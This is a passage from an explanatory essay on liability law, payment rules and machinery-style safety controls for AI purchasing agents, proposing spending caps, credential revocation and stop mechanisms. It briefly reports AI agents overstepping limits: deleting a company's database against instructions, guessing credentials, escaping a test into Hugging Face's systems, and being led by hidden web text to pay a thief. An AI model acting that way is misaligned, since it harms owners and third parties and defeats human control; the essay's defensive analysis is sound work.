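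Contracts can also divide financial risks more sensibly than courts can. Suppose that each year one customer in 200 loses €60,000 to a purchasing mistake. A supplier that promised to cover all these losses would have to charge every customer about €300 more a year. The warehouse might prefer to keep the €300 and limit the agent to €2,000 an order. The warehouse knows how much film it needs and how much money is in the account, and the supplier does not. A larger company with more at stake could pay for the guarantee or buy insurance.

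In *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982), William Bishop added the economic argument that one person's financial loss is often partly another's gain. That is not true of a physical injury such as a broken wrist. If the film cost its manufacturer €45,000 to make and the warehouse can resell it for €35,000, the warehouse has lost €25,000, but the manufacturer, which sold the film directly, has made a profit of €15,000. Society is worse off by only €10,000, the difference between what the film cost to make and what it is now worth. Making the agent's supplier pay the full €25,000 would therefore encourage it to spend too much on prevention.

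Herbosch gives another reason for caution, specific to AI. New systems may benefit society in ways that neither their developers nor their first users can capture, so imposing liability too readily could discourage useful products. He thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk. This is a reasonable argument for subsidies or a compensation fund, but it would be a poor reason to leave the whole loss with the people harmed.

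The case for excluding the warehouse's €60,000 loss is fairly strong, since the warehouse could have set a spending limit. However, small businesses rarely negotiate with software suppliers, and the standard terms they accept commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer has paid in a year. Even so, a business that dislikes the terms can give the agent less access, and a law against unfair terms would address the imbalance more directly than a new definition of damage.

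### Victims who have no contract with the agent's owner

Suppose the warehouse shares a loading dock with a flower importer, and both companies reserve times through the dock operator's website. The purchasing agent needs room for its film and, because of an error in the website, cancels the importer's slot. The importer's lorry waits until the next day. If €60,000 worth of flowers wilt, the importer has suffered damage to property and may be able to sue the warehouse for negligence. If the flowers stay fresh but their buyer has meanwhile bought from someone else, the importer has suffered pure economic loss and in many countries probably cannot sue for negligence.

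The argument from contract does not work here because the importer never agreed to deal with the agent and may not have known that it existed. The importer could not have asked for a lower price in return for the risk, or set a spending limit. It could have insured itself against missed deliveries, but it would then be paying premiums for a danger that only the warehouse and the agent's supplier could reduce. Herbosch's article on liability for agents similarly distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle from a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in her treatment.

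The fear of unlimited claims is more serious, but it mainly concerns people affected indirectly, such as a victim's customers. The importer is a single, identifiable company, and the agent cancelled its own reservation. Hugging Face was in a similar position in 2026. A court could allow claims by those whose accounts, data or systems an agent directly altered or entered, and still refuse claims by their customers. That distinction would sometimes be arbitrary, but so is a rule that makes the importer's claim depend on whether its flowers wilt.

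Some courts have tried something like this. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak at a railway yard had forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark airport. New Jersey's Supreme Court let the airline sue for its lost business because the railway had reason to know that its carelessness would harm this particular airline. Few other states have followed. French law has no general rule against claims for pure economic loss. Its courts instead limit liability to losses that are certain and follow directly from the fault. French businesses can still buy liability insurance, which suggests that the danger of unlimited claims is easy to exaggerate, though procedure and the size of awards also differ between countries.

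Some specific laws also allow claims that the economic loss rule would otherwise block. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of an intrusion sue for the cost of investigating it and restoring their data, usually once they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. That fits the harm at Hugging Face far better than any definition in the table. But the defendant must have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the Act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. The Act therefore covers the loss but assumes that a person decided to break in, and a developer whose agent escaped from a test probably did not intend it to enter anyone's systems.

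The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" from a breach of its rules, and it doesn't require intent. The damage can be purely financial. A driver could use the regulation if an agent lost his booking because a company in the EU had failed to keep his personal data secure. The flower importer could not use it, because it protects individuals and a delivery slot is not normally personal data.

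### Reporting losses without compensating them

The reasons for excluding economic loss all concern compensation, so they are much weaker for laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on serious incidents, which require companies to report incidents to the authorities. A report does not give thousands of strangers a right to sue, and contracts don't reliably inform regulators, because companies that settle a dispute privately often prefer to keep it quiet. If every supplier of purchasing agents has paid a few customers for runaway orders, nobody outside those companies may know how common the problem is.

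The remaining objection is that authorities would receive too many trivial reports. EU cybersecurity law addresses this with thresholds. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers companies in important sectors, an incident can be significant without injuring anyone if it has caused "financial loss for the entity concerned" or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers and several other digital businesses, the Commission has set the threshold at a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A €60,000 loss would exceed it only for a company with a turnover below €1.2 million.

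Even so, the directive would not cover the stretch film order. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The deletion of PocketOS's database and the intrusion at Hugging Face would both fit that definition. The purchasing agent compromised none of these properties, because it used its own credentials, the supplier's system worked correctly, and the records of the order are accurate.

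## Can guards, safety distances and emergency stops be rewritten for software?

The warehouse can't count on using the law to recover the €60,000 it spent on unwanted film, so it needs controls that prevent such orders or keep them small. Machine designers already have a long list of controls in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which includes requirements for guards, starting and stopping. The requirements are written for moving parts, but a software engineer can achieve the purpose of many of them by other means.

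### Starting, stopping and losing the connection

The rules on starting and stopping need the fewest changes, because they are mostly about commands. Several could apply to the purchasing agent almost as written.

| Rule in Annex III | Purpose | Same rule for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| A machine starts only when someone deliberately operates a control | People can safely approach an idle machine | A server reboot doesn't set the agent buying again |
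| The stop control has priority over the start controls | Conflicting commands end in a stop | A scheduled task can't restart an agent that someone has stopped |
| Releasing the emergency stop permits a restart but doesn't cause one | Someone has time to find the fault | Restoring the agent's access doesn't send the orders still in its queue |
| Stop controls also halt linked equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running | No part of a production line carries on alone | One command stops every copy of the agent |
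| Settings can't change in an uncontrolled way that could cause danger | The machine stays within the limits its maker assessed | The agent can't raise its own spending limit |
| If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts stop or can't start | Nobody relies on a broken safeguard | If the spending check is offline, no orders go out |

The rule on starting needs care because companies buy agents to start work on their own. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode start or restart without anyone's intervention, "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". The agent could therefore reorder film whenever stock ran low. But if somebody has stopped it because of a mistake, a person should decide when it resumes.

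These rules are reliable only if something other than the language model enforces them. Jason Lemkin's order to Replit's agent to change nothing was only a warning, like a sign on a machine, and it didn't prevent the deletion. In the warehouse, ordinary code between the agent and its suppliers could check before every order whether someone had pressed stop. If someone had, the model might go on producing requests, but the code would keep them from reaching the suppliers.

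Losing the connection is harder to deal with. Under Section 1.2.6, an interruption in the power supply or the communication network must not lead to a hazardous situation, and most machines can meet this requirement by stopping. If the connection drops after the agent sends an order but before the confirmation arrives, the agent can't tell whether the supplier received the order. If it tries again, it may buy the film twice, and if it doesn't, there may be no film. Programmers solve this by giving each order a unique number, so the supplier's system recognises a repeat and returns the original confirmation. This works only if the supplier's system supports it, which the agent's developer can't ensure.

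### A fence around the bank account

Section 1.4 of Annex III describes several kinds of guard. A fixed guard comes off only with tools. A movable guard, such as a gate, often has an interlock, which prevents the dangerous functions from starting until the gate is closed and stops them when it opens. If a worker could reach the moving parts before they stopped, a lock must keep the gate shut until the danger has passed.

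All of these have reasonable software equivalents. Withholding a permission works like a fixed guard if only an administrator with a separate login can grant it. The equivalent of an interlock is a condition that ordinary code checks before an action goes through. For example, the payment program could refuse any invoice that lacks a matching order and delivery record, which would probably have stopped the forged one. The program could also work like a locked gate by blocking payments to a supplier's new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

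SafeGate, a more elaborate system built by Obi and colleagues, screens commands to robots. It asks a language model to list the hazards in a command, considering the task, the surroundings and the user in turn. It then matches each hazard to a human-written template and applies fixed rules to determine whether to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person. It rejects any command with a severe hazard that cannot be prevented. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one.

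An authorised command comes with a "contract" of conditions that the system checks while the robot works. Some must hold throughout, some must hold before a given action, and some halt the robot immediately if they are met. A contract for the purchasing agent could require open orders to stay below €5,000, allow each payment only after the goods arrive, and halt the agent if it placed more than five orders in a minute.

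Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands. It accepted markedly fewer defective commands than the systems they compared it with, while still accepting most harmless ones. Obi and colleagues criticise ordinary rule-checking because it catches only what an engineer thought to check for. SafeGate reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because a language model still has to identify the hazard. If the model misses one, the rules have nothing to check and SafeGate authorises the command. For purchasing, where most orders look alike, a short list of fixed limits may be more dependable than using a model to predict everything that could go wrong.

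Robot engineers can also correct a command instead of blocking it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends a filter between the learned model and the motors that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This usually makes sense for a robot arm, since a slightly slower movement still delivers the box. A filter could also reduce the size of a film order, but paying a smaller amount on a forged invoice would still be wrong, so the payment program has to be able to block the payment entirely.

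Guards must also be hard to bypass and must let people do their work. The second requirement supports the first because workers are tempted to remove a guard that slows them down. Similarly, a manager who has to approve an agent's every order, even for a roll of tape, may eventually give the agent his own password. A software guard therefore needs to let routine orders through and require approval only for unusual ones.

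### Credentials instead of energy

When a machine or its dangerous functions have stopped, Section 1.2.4.1 requires the energy supply to the relevant actuators to be off. A motor without power can't move the arm, even if the control program is faulty. Cutting the electricity to a software agent's server may stop one copy, but the agent's orders take effect through its credential. If the supplier stops accepting that credential, the agent can't buy anything, wherever it runs.

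The regulation also permits a stop that leaves the power on, if there is an operational reason and the machine monitors and maintains the stop. An agent that its owner has paused but not disconnected is in a similar state. It still has the account credentials, so another program should check that it stays paused.

American rules on repair work are stricter about what counts as cutting off energy. Before a worker services a machine, the employer normally has to isolate it from its energy sources and lock the isolating device in the off position, a procedure called lockout. *29 CFR 1910.147*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires an isolating device to be mechanical and to physically prevent the transmission or release of energy. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't count.

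The American workplace safety agency applied this definition of an isolating device strictly when Rockwell Automation asked about a system called ElectroGuard (OSHA, 2007). When a worker locked a remote station, the system cut off the energy where it entered the machine. Rockwell pointed to three industry standards that the system met, but OSHA still refused to accept it as an isolating device because it worked through control circuits. The agency would accept it only for minor servicing, such as routine tool changes during production.

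By that definition, the only way to lock out a software agent is to physically disconnect the computers it runs on, because withdrawing a credential is itself an instruction to a program. A padlocked switch protects a worker because neither a software fault nor a colleague pressing the wrong button can undo it. The warehouse can still get some of that protection by withdrawing the agent's credential at the bank, whose systems the agent doesn't control, and by letting only the person who withdrew it restore it.

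A similar principle appears in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the standard now covers remote control over a network and sets out when local control has priority. The purchasing agent runs on its supplier's server, so the warehouse has no local controls for the agent itself. The closest equivalent is the warehouse's control over access to its own accounts.

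Lockout also covers energy stored in the machine, such as a compressed spring. Scheduled payments and queued orders are comparable in software. Some access tokens, which are temporary credentials, also keep working until they expire, even if the owner has withdrawn the permission behind them. Anyone taking an agent out of service has to deal with these too.

The American rule may soon change. OSHA asked about control-circuit devices and robotics in its 2019 request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to publish a proposed rule by November 2026, which would probably cover computer-based controls. In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA argues that technological advances may have made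 such controls safer. If the agency accepts them, devices could be judged mainly by how reliably they prevent movement, however they are built. That test makes sense for credentials too, although the rule would still protect only people who service equipment.

### Permissions instead of space

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". For the purchasing agent, the nearest equivalent is a list of permissions. The "task" part is easy to apply to software. For example, the warehouse could let the agent order forty listed products from five approved suppliers and do nothing else.

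The "movement space" half translates less well, because a permission specifies a type of action without limiting its effects. The permission to message staff looked harmless, but the agent used it to send a worker into the aisle beside the robot arm. Unlike an arm, an agent can also extend its own reach, as one of Google's Gemini models did by guessing credentials. Even an agent that never does this may ask a colleague or another agent to do something its own permissions rule out.

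Permissions are still the best substitute for a movement space, but the company also has to keep other passwords out of the agent's reach, and the systems the agent contacts have to reject its guesses.

### How far away, and how much money?

Some robots work near people without a fence. Sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before the two get too close. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap the system may allow between a person and any dangerous moving part:

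S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for an outstretched arm that the sensors haven't yet detected, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes that specification's formulas in an annex that anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply.

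Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse's arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. Before the three allowances, the distance is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) = 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.31 metres.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* uses 0.33 metres for the allowances in a similar example, which would bring the total to 1.64 metres. If the warehouse had only 1.5 metres to spare, it could slow the arm to just under 0.9 metres per second, improve the brakes or put up a barrier.

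The purchasing agent needs a different calculation. Suppose an error makes it place two €500 orders every second, and someone takes 60 seconds to notice and stop it. The loss is

2 × €500 × 60 = €60,000,

spread over 120 orders. If the payment program refuses to let total spending go above €5,000, the agent gets through ten orders in about five seconds and can place no more. The supervisor still takes a minute to notice, but the delay no longer affects the size of the loss.

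| | Robot arm | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Person at 1.6 m/s, arm at 1 m/s | €1,000 a second |
| Time to react and stop | 0.6 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Result | A gap of 1.31 metres, plus allowances | A loss of €60,000 |
| Effect of a slower reaction | 0.26 metres for each extra 0.1 seconds | €1,000 for each extra second |
| Control that doesn't depend on reaction time | A fence | A €5,000 cap, which allows ten orders |

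The robot hurts nobody if it keeps its distance, but the agent causes a loss with its first unwanted order. Distance protects the worker because it gives the machine time to stop, and the warehouse could gain time too by having its suppliers hold each order before acting on it. If someone noticed the error after a minute, a 60-second hold would let them cancel all 120 orders, but with a 30-second hold half would already have gone through, at a cost of €30,000. A minute's delay hardly matters for packaging film, but it would make some other jobs impossible, such as trading shares at current prices.

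The robot calculation is also better founded. Its walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats this speed as a constant set by the standard, so a designer can't assume that people will walk more slowly. The 60 seconds used for the agent is a guess. A supervisor watching the screen might react sooner, and overnight nobody may react at all. If the agent's access token kept working for an hour after someone withdrew its permission, the agent could place another 7,200 orders, worth €3.6 million in total, provided the money lasted.

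*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* points out that the time an AI model takes to compute its answer is part of the robot's reaction time, and so directly affects a safety distance. It describes this link as much weaker in most screen-based AI services, where a slow answer is usually just poor service. Delay matters again for an agent that spends money, but the delay that loses money is in the monitoring. A slow purchasing model is safer, because it places fewer orders before anyone notices a problem.

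### Limits on force and limits on loss

When people and robots have to work closer together than the separation distance allows, engineers limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a simple estimate of the force in a brief collision:

F = v√(kμ)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines their masses. Halving the speed halves the force, and padding reduces the force by making the contact softer. Designers also check the pressure, because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge than through a broad surface.

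Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for a brief blow and for trapping. The limits come from research on pain and remain guidance, although the standard requires integrators to measure the contact. These limits have less of a counterpart in software than any other protective measure. Human hands are similar enough for one table to cover them all, but no standards committee could publish a tolerable loss for every company, because a €5,000 loss may be trivial for a supermarket chain and ruinous for a small florist.

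The general idea still applies to software. Force limits are meant to keep contact harmless when it happens, and the €5,000 cap is meant to do the same for mistakes. The cap sets an exposure limit, the largest loss an agent can cause before a control or a person stops it. The owner has to choose the figure based on what the business can afford to lose and how much the agent needs to spend on a normal day.

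Small details determine whether the limit holds:

- It has to apply to total spending. A limit of €2,000 per order would have allowed every one of the 120 orders, because each cost only €500.
- All copies of the agent have to share it. Ten copies with a €5,000 cap each can lose €50,000.
- The payment program has to set the money aside before it sends the order. Otherwise two copies that both see €500 left can both spend it.
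- If the cap resets every night, the possible loss over an unattended week is €35,000.

Some losses have no price that a program can add up in advance. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data, for example, would not have triggered a spending cap by doing so. The equivalent for data is to limit how much one credential can destroy, for example by keeping backups in an account the agent can't access. The most the company could then lose is the data added since the last backup, and its owner can plan for that amount.

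### What a stop button leaves behind

Section 1.2.4.3 of the Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk", for example because it wouldn't make them stop any sooner. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would have been almost useless. A stop button on the purchasing agent would limit a long series of bad orders, but the agent would still need the cap.

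Even in robotics, standing still with the power off isn't always safe, because a robot on two legs may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. Engineers therefore have to work from the slowest stop they have measured. A humanoid may also be walking towards a person when the alarm sounds, which leaves less time to stop.

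Software agents have this difficulty more often because their work extends over several systems. Suppose the purchasing agent handles each order in four steps: it sets money aside in the budget, places the order, books a slot at the loading dock and enters the expected delivery in the stock records. If someone presses stop after the second step, film is on its way but the stock records don't show it. The next person to check sees low stock and orders more. Letting the agent finish its current order before it stops would avoid this, but that is the wrong choice if the order itself is the mistake.

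An emergency stop may also miss some copies of the agent, because the supplier may run them on several servers. Cloud services commonly restart a program that has stopped unexpectedly, which keeps websites running but conflicts with the rule against unexpected starts. If all the copies share a credential, withdrawing it removes their access at once. If each copy has its own credential, the warehouse needs an up-to-date list of them, which may be incomplete if the agent can create further agents.

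A stop button cannot undo orders that suppliers have already accepted. The film may be on a lorry, and the warehouse may have to pay for it. The regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the machine and, where necessary, trigger "certain safeguard movements". For example, a press might open its jaws to release a trapped hand. Stopping the purchasing agent could similarly cancel every order that no supplier has yet accepted, as the kill functions in trading systems cancel unexecuted orders.

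Stopping the agent also ends its useful work. If the same agent pays the staff, shutting it down the day before payday harms people who had nothing to do with the error. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with robots, which can fail in a position from which they cannot continue the original plan and so need a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. Similarly, the warehouse could switch to a fixed reordering rule and have a clerk pay the wages. The switch is safe only if the clerk still has access to the accounts and knows how to do the work.

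### Undoing what the agent did

An unfinished job is usually easy to undo within a single database. Programmers group several changes into a transaction, and if one fails, the database discards them all. But the four steps of a film order involve different companies, and no single database covers them all. Each step takes effect immediately, and other people start to rely on it.

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long jobs that a program can't keep open as one transaction. They called such a job a saga. Its designer divides it into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and writes a compensating transaction for each one that may need undoing, C₁ for T₁ and C₂ for T₂. If the job fails after step j, the system works backwards:

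T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If the purchasing agent's job failed after the dock booking, the system would release the slot, cancel the order and return the money to the budget. This works very well for half-finished jobs, because the designer plans how to undo the steps before anything goes wrong. It also helps with finished but unwanted orders if the supplier accepts returns. The supplier in the earlier example refused, but if another took the film back for a 20% fee, returning all 120 orders would cost €12,000, and returning the ten that the cap allowed would cost €1,000.

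Compensation doesn't restore the world to its earlier state, though. When the agent cancelled the flower importer's slot at the loading dock, the operator could have given the slot back an hour later, but the lorry might have left by then. A supplier may have turned away another customer to fill the warehouse's order. An instant bank transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and a fraudster who receives one won't send the money back. The operator can recover a deleted file only if a copy exists, and nobody can make a competitor forget a price list that the agent sent by mistake.

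The compensating step can also fail, or make things worse. An agent that has confused cartons with rolls may make the same mistake when it works out what to return. Ordinary code or a person should therefore carry out the reversal, using a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

Because of these limits, a designer should put steps that nobody can undo as late as possible, with the strictest checks just before them. The agent can compare prices and draft orders freely, because drafts are easy to delete. Placing an order that the supplier allows customers to cancel needs little more than the cap. An instant payment to a new account, or the deletion of the only copy of something, justifies asking a person to approve it. Reserving approval for steps like these also means people have fewer requests to review.

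The agent or a manager can correct the message to the night shift, but only if the correction arrives before anyone acts. At 1.6 metres per second, a worker 20 metres from the aisle reaches it in 12.5 seconds, so a correction sent after a minute comes too late. A working interlock on the fence would have protected him better, because it would have stopped the arm as soon as the gate opened, whatever the agent had written.

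## Who is responsible when an agent pays or signs a contract?

When the purchasing agent orders film, it commits the warehouse to a contract, and when it pays, it moves money out of the company's account. Neither act requires a body, and payment and contract law have long applied to machines such as vending machines and cash dispensers. But many of their rules depend on what a person agreed to, and when an agent orders film overnight, perhaps nobody agreed to that particular order.

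After a bad order, the warehouse could try to get its money back by asking its bank to reverse the payment or by arguing that it has no binding contract with the seller.

### Handing an agent the debit card

A federal rule called Regulation E requires American banks to refund consumers for most unauthorised electronic transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* adds that the bank can charge her that amount only if it has already told her about her liability, its business days and how to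 report a problem.

Suppose a consumer gives a shopping agent her debit card details, and the agent spends $900 on groceries instead of $90. She probably gets no refund, whether the agent is treated as her tool or as acting for the company that runs it. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent is not a person. If the agent is her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the company started it, she gave that company her card details, and the regulation excludes from refunds any transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave access. Under the official commentary, she is "fully liable" even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them.

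She remains liable for such transfers until she tells the bank that they are no longer authorised. Switching the agent off does not count as telling the bank, so if a copy keeps running, she may have to pay for what it buys.

The analysis is different when a criminal makes the payment. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* classify a transfer as unauthorised if a hacker makes it with account details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with. Her carelessness does not increase her liability, and she cannot sign these rights away. If a thief copied the card details from the agent's supplier, the bank would therefore bear most of the loss.

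It is less clear what happens if the thief never obtains the details but hides text on a web page that causes the agent to pay him. The consumer could argue that the thief started the transfer by manipulating her software. The bank would reply that the agent used access she had given it, much as if the thief had tricked a co-worker to whom she had given access. The consumer's argument fits the purpose of the rule better, because she did not choose the payment, just as the victim of a stolen card does not, but the rule's wording gives the bank a serious defence.

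None of this protects the warehouse, because Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State commercial law governs American business accounts. It normally binds the customer to a payment order if the bank properly followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

### Approval by phone and fingerprint

European payment law assumes that a person is present when a payment is made. Under the current Payment Services Directive, banks must normally use strong customer authentication for online payments. This requires the customer to supply two of three kinds of proof: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). The bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, so that it becomes invalid if either changes.

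Requiring a person to approve a payment is a useful control on agents, though legislators designed the requirement to stop thieves. An agent can prepare the payment, but the person may notice a mistake when a request to approve €40,000 appears on their phone.

However, banks can skip the check for some payments, including many of up to €30, payments to payees on the customer's trusted list and repeated payments of the same amount. The check also isn't required when a seller collects a payment under a permission that the customer authenticated earlier. Companies that want agents to shop unattended have good reason to use these kinds of payment. Under the directive, a customer has eight weeks to reclaim a payment collected by a seller if the permission did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected.

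An owner can also defeat the check by giving the agent her password and access to the text messages that carry her codes. The bank then receives a correctly authenticated payment. The bank's record of the payment doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised it, but she may have been grossly negligent in handing over her codes, in which case she bears the loss. Banks and business customers can agree to drop several of these protections, so the warehouse may not have them.

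A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules. EU governments and the Parliament reached a deal in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and the Parliament's second reading comes next. According to the software company Finologee, the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and will generally apply 21 months after that. Even if the EU published it before the end of 2026, most of it would not apply until about October 2028.

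The regulation keeps strong customer authentication. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation specifies more precisely when this check applies and clarifies how payments started by sellers are treated. The regulation also gives consumers a right to refunds, subject to conditions, when a fraudster impersonates their bank.

Two other changes would help with agents. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that banks will have to offer spending limits and refuse a payment if the payee's name does not match the account number. Banks in the euro area already check names on ordinary transfers, but they only warn the customer, which is little use if the customer's software ignores the warning. A refusal would have stopped the purchasing agent from paying the forged invoice, provided the fraudster's account was not in the supplier's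 name.

### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are meanwhile building records of what an agent's owner agreed to. Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025, with support from companies including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on "mandates", which are digital documents that carry cryptographic signatures. In that version, a purchase with the owner present works roughly as follows:

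1. The owner asks for ten pallets of film. The agent restates the request in an intent mandate, which can also name permitted sellers and products and set an expiry time.
2. The seller's system returns a cart listing the goods, the price and the delivery terms. The seller signs it, which commits the seller to the offer.
3. The owner sees the cart and the payment method on her own device and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The device signs a code calculated from the contents, so any later change would be detectable.
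4. A separate payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the owner was present. The bank can still ask for more proof.

If the owner will be away, she signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent buys when the mandate's conditions are met. A seller who doubts that an offer matches the mandate can ask her to confirm it.

The signatures are good evidence that someone using the owner's device approved a particular document and that nobody altered it afterwards. If the owner approved a cart of 100 pallets, she can hardly blame the agent. If she signed only an intent mandate for ten pallets and the agent bought 100, the record shows that the agent exceeded its instructions. It may also show that the seller had the mandate and could have seen the discrepancy, which matters in contract law.

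The record is weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because the agent writes the restatement of her request. If the agent changes "ten" to "100" and she signs without reading, the protocol preserves the error. A mandate also doesn't determine who pays; the bank, the card network and the courts decide that under their own rules.

### Contracts that nobody read

The main American statute on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text for state legislatures. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. It also allows an electronic agent and a person to form a contract.

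The drafters' commentary includes an example much like a purchasing agent, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain information about stock. The commentary treats the order as the act of the computer's owner. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

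Section 10's most generous rule on errors applies only to human beings. If a person types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's automated website, and the site gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel. She must promptly report the mistake, return the goods or follow the seller's instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. If a software agent makes the same error, its owner cannot use this rule, because the agent is not an individual.

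Another part of the section may help the owner. If buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, the one who followed it can cancel an order if the procedure would have caught the error. The warehouse could therefore agree with its regular suppliers that their systems will send back the total for confirmation before accepting an order. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

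The UN trade law commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), adopted in July 2024, is a newer text for national legislatures. It expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models do. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide to the law lists factors that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

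The seller may be unable to enforce an order even if it is attributed to the warehouse. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the seller from relying on the order if the warehouse could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the warehouse did not expect it. The drafters considered a separate rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the question to judges.

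Singapore's highest court faced that question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, up to the time of the trades. The majority found that he had not known anyone would trade at such a price by mistake, so the contracts stood. Article 8 gives the mistaken party more protection, because it also counts what the other side should have known.

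Businesses can address this question in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved, contains clauses for companies whose systems trade with each other. In the draft, an "unexpected outcome" can be an action that falls outside the limits set in the contract, that the parties could not reasonably expect, or that departs from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. Under one option, a company can escape responsibility for such an action only if it promptly notifies the other side.

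If a contract caps orders at 20 pallets, an order for 100 is unexpected, and nobody has to argue about what was reasonable. The third definition suits the buyer, but the seller may have no way to check the buyer's settings, so it would be taking on a risk it cannot assess.

### The airline's chatbot

Sellers use software too, and one company has tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

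British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. The tribunal said Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

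*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small claims decision that binds no other court. It concerns a careless statement, one of the few situations in which common-law courts readily compensate pure economic loss, and the chatbot gave information without buying or signing anything. The reasoning is still hard to reject, because a company that earns money through a program on its website can't sensibly treat the program as a separate party when it makes a mistake.

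### Ten pallets or a hundred

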